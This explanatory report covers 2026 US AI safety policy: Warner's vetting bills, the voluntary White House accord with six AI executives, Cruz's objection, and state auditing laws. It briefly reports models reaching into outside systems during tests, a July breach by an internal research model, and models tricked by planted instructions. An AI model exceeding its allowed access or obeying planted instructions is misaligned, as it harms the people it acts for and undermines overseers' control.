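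In December 2024, before the agent boom, a bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney proposed a version of the idea in the U.S. Senate. The bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later.

For agents, a review at release comes too late to prevent harm during testing, as in July, and too early to examine what customers build. A reviewer could find that a model is easy to trick with planted instructions, but could not know that a manufacturer would later connect it to a bank account and let it pay strangers. Supporters can answer that the review is meant for catastrophic risks, which depend more on the model than on any one customer. That is a good answer, but it leaves everyday harm by agents to other rules.

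### The accord and the blocked bill

An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 lets the federal government vet the most advanced AI models for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to make testing compulsory. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes the bill he introduced in July, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists its penalties. In September he tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

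| Measure | What developers would do | Who would check | If a company refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Let the government vet a model for up to a month before release | Federal agencies | No penalty |
| Warner's July bill | Register the model and give the NSA a copy at least 21 days before release | The NSA | At least $100,000 a day while the model stays available |
| White House accord, 29 September | Set up internal controls and have them audited | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
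| Warner's September bill | Give access at least 45 days before release, write safety plans and report incidents | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | The board's standards would be enforceable |

The accord's signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump also signed it and posted the two-page text online. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, an independent auditor should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee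 everyone involved.

Those layers apply to frontier models (the most advanced ones) and do not limit what an agent may do on its own. The clause on hacking comes closest to such a limit, and it followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Because the accord covers training, it would also apply to internal research models like the one in the July breach.

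As far as anyone can tell, the accord's design draws little on research on agents. Banks have long separated the people who run a risky activity from those who check it and those who audit the checks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied that model to AI developers, but an executive or a White House lawyer could have taken it from banking. The six companies already had several of the accord's practices in place, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

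Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord therefore belongs at the "promised" level. The signatories left open the possibility of turning its steps into law "over time", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

On the Senate floor the same day, Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, which did not yet have a number. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. A senator who makes this request for a contested bill usually expects to lose and wants opponents to object in public. The failure is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

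Besides early access, Warner's bill would have required developers to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. According to Roll Call, the bill gave the board access to models but did not require the board's approval for release. This bill too was about models, and Warner told the Senate he had pared it down as far as possible. He named "agent liability" among the matters Congress might miss if it failed to get safety right.

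His July bill was slightly broader. The text released by the U.S. Senate (2026) counts a system that combines several models as a frontier model if the system performs well at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. A group of agents with such abilities might qualify, but an agent that handles invoices would not, however little supervision it had.

### Since September

Warner said on 1 October that he would keep pushing the bill and that he expected Congress to be away until after the 3 November elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His co-sponsor Brian Schatz argued for setting rules before something "horrifying" happens, in an interview with Grube (2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The senior Democrat on Cruz's committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks in October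 (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The executive branch meanwhile issued its voluntary incident practices.

Cruz had been negotiating a rival bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In mid-September, Stan reported that Senate negotiators wanted the power to block unsafe models, which went further than the access in Warner's bill. But by the day of the accord the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the election and the start of the new Congress in January, when bills that have not passed lapse.

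States moved faster. In 2026 Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the country's first law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to the California State Senate. The law puts part of what the accord promises at the "required" level, at least in Illinois, but auditing a company's safety practices is a weaker check than reviewing each model before release.

### Too early, or too much influence?

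Opponents of mandatory review argue that it would be premature and help foreign competitors, especially China. There is good evidence that this worry affected decisions. In May, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the executive order because, he said, an earlier draft "could have been a blocker" to the US lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026). The version he signed kept the vetting voluntary.

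Cruz also cited the race with China, and he objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said that he would prefer a role for independent judges and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. A House draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI in return.

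China's own rules weaken the competition argument. Since 2023 China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. These checks focus on content, including political content, so they are not a model for Warner's board. The 45-day wait is also only about two weeks longer than the voluntary vetting that Trump accepted, so the bill would mainly have made vetting mandatory.

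The other explanation is that the companies had more influence than the researchers. On the day Cruz objected, the executives had lunch with Trump, members of his cabinet and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. Johnson then praised the industry's "statement of principles" but did not commit to any legislation. When Trump was asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

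In August 2025, Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Schatz told the Senate that companies approaching record stock-market listings could not be expected to put safety above their share price.

But the companies did not all want the same thing. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry leaders asking for rules that Trump and Congress were not rushing to write. At least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley, also wanted mandatory testing. If policy had simply followed the industry's public requests, there should have been a law.

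Companies may ask for regulation in general but oppose it in a particular bill. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the US lead. Competition and company influence overlap as explanations, because companies are among those making the competition argument, and a politician could repeat it from conviction or because donors like it.

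Access to the White House helps explain why the accord had no penalties and included much that the companies already did. It explains Cruz's objection less well, because he was negotiating his own federal safety bill and disagreed with Democrats about its contents. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, attributed the dispute to how far the bill should go. No public evidence shows that a company asked Cruz to object. His stated conditions, a smaller role for the Commerce Department and limits on state laws, would also suit companies that don't want to follow different laws in each state.
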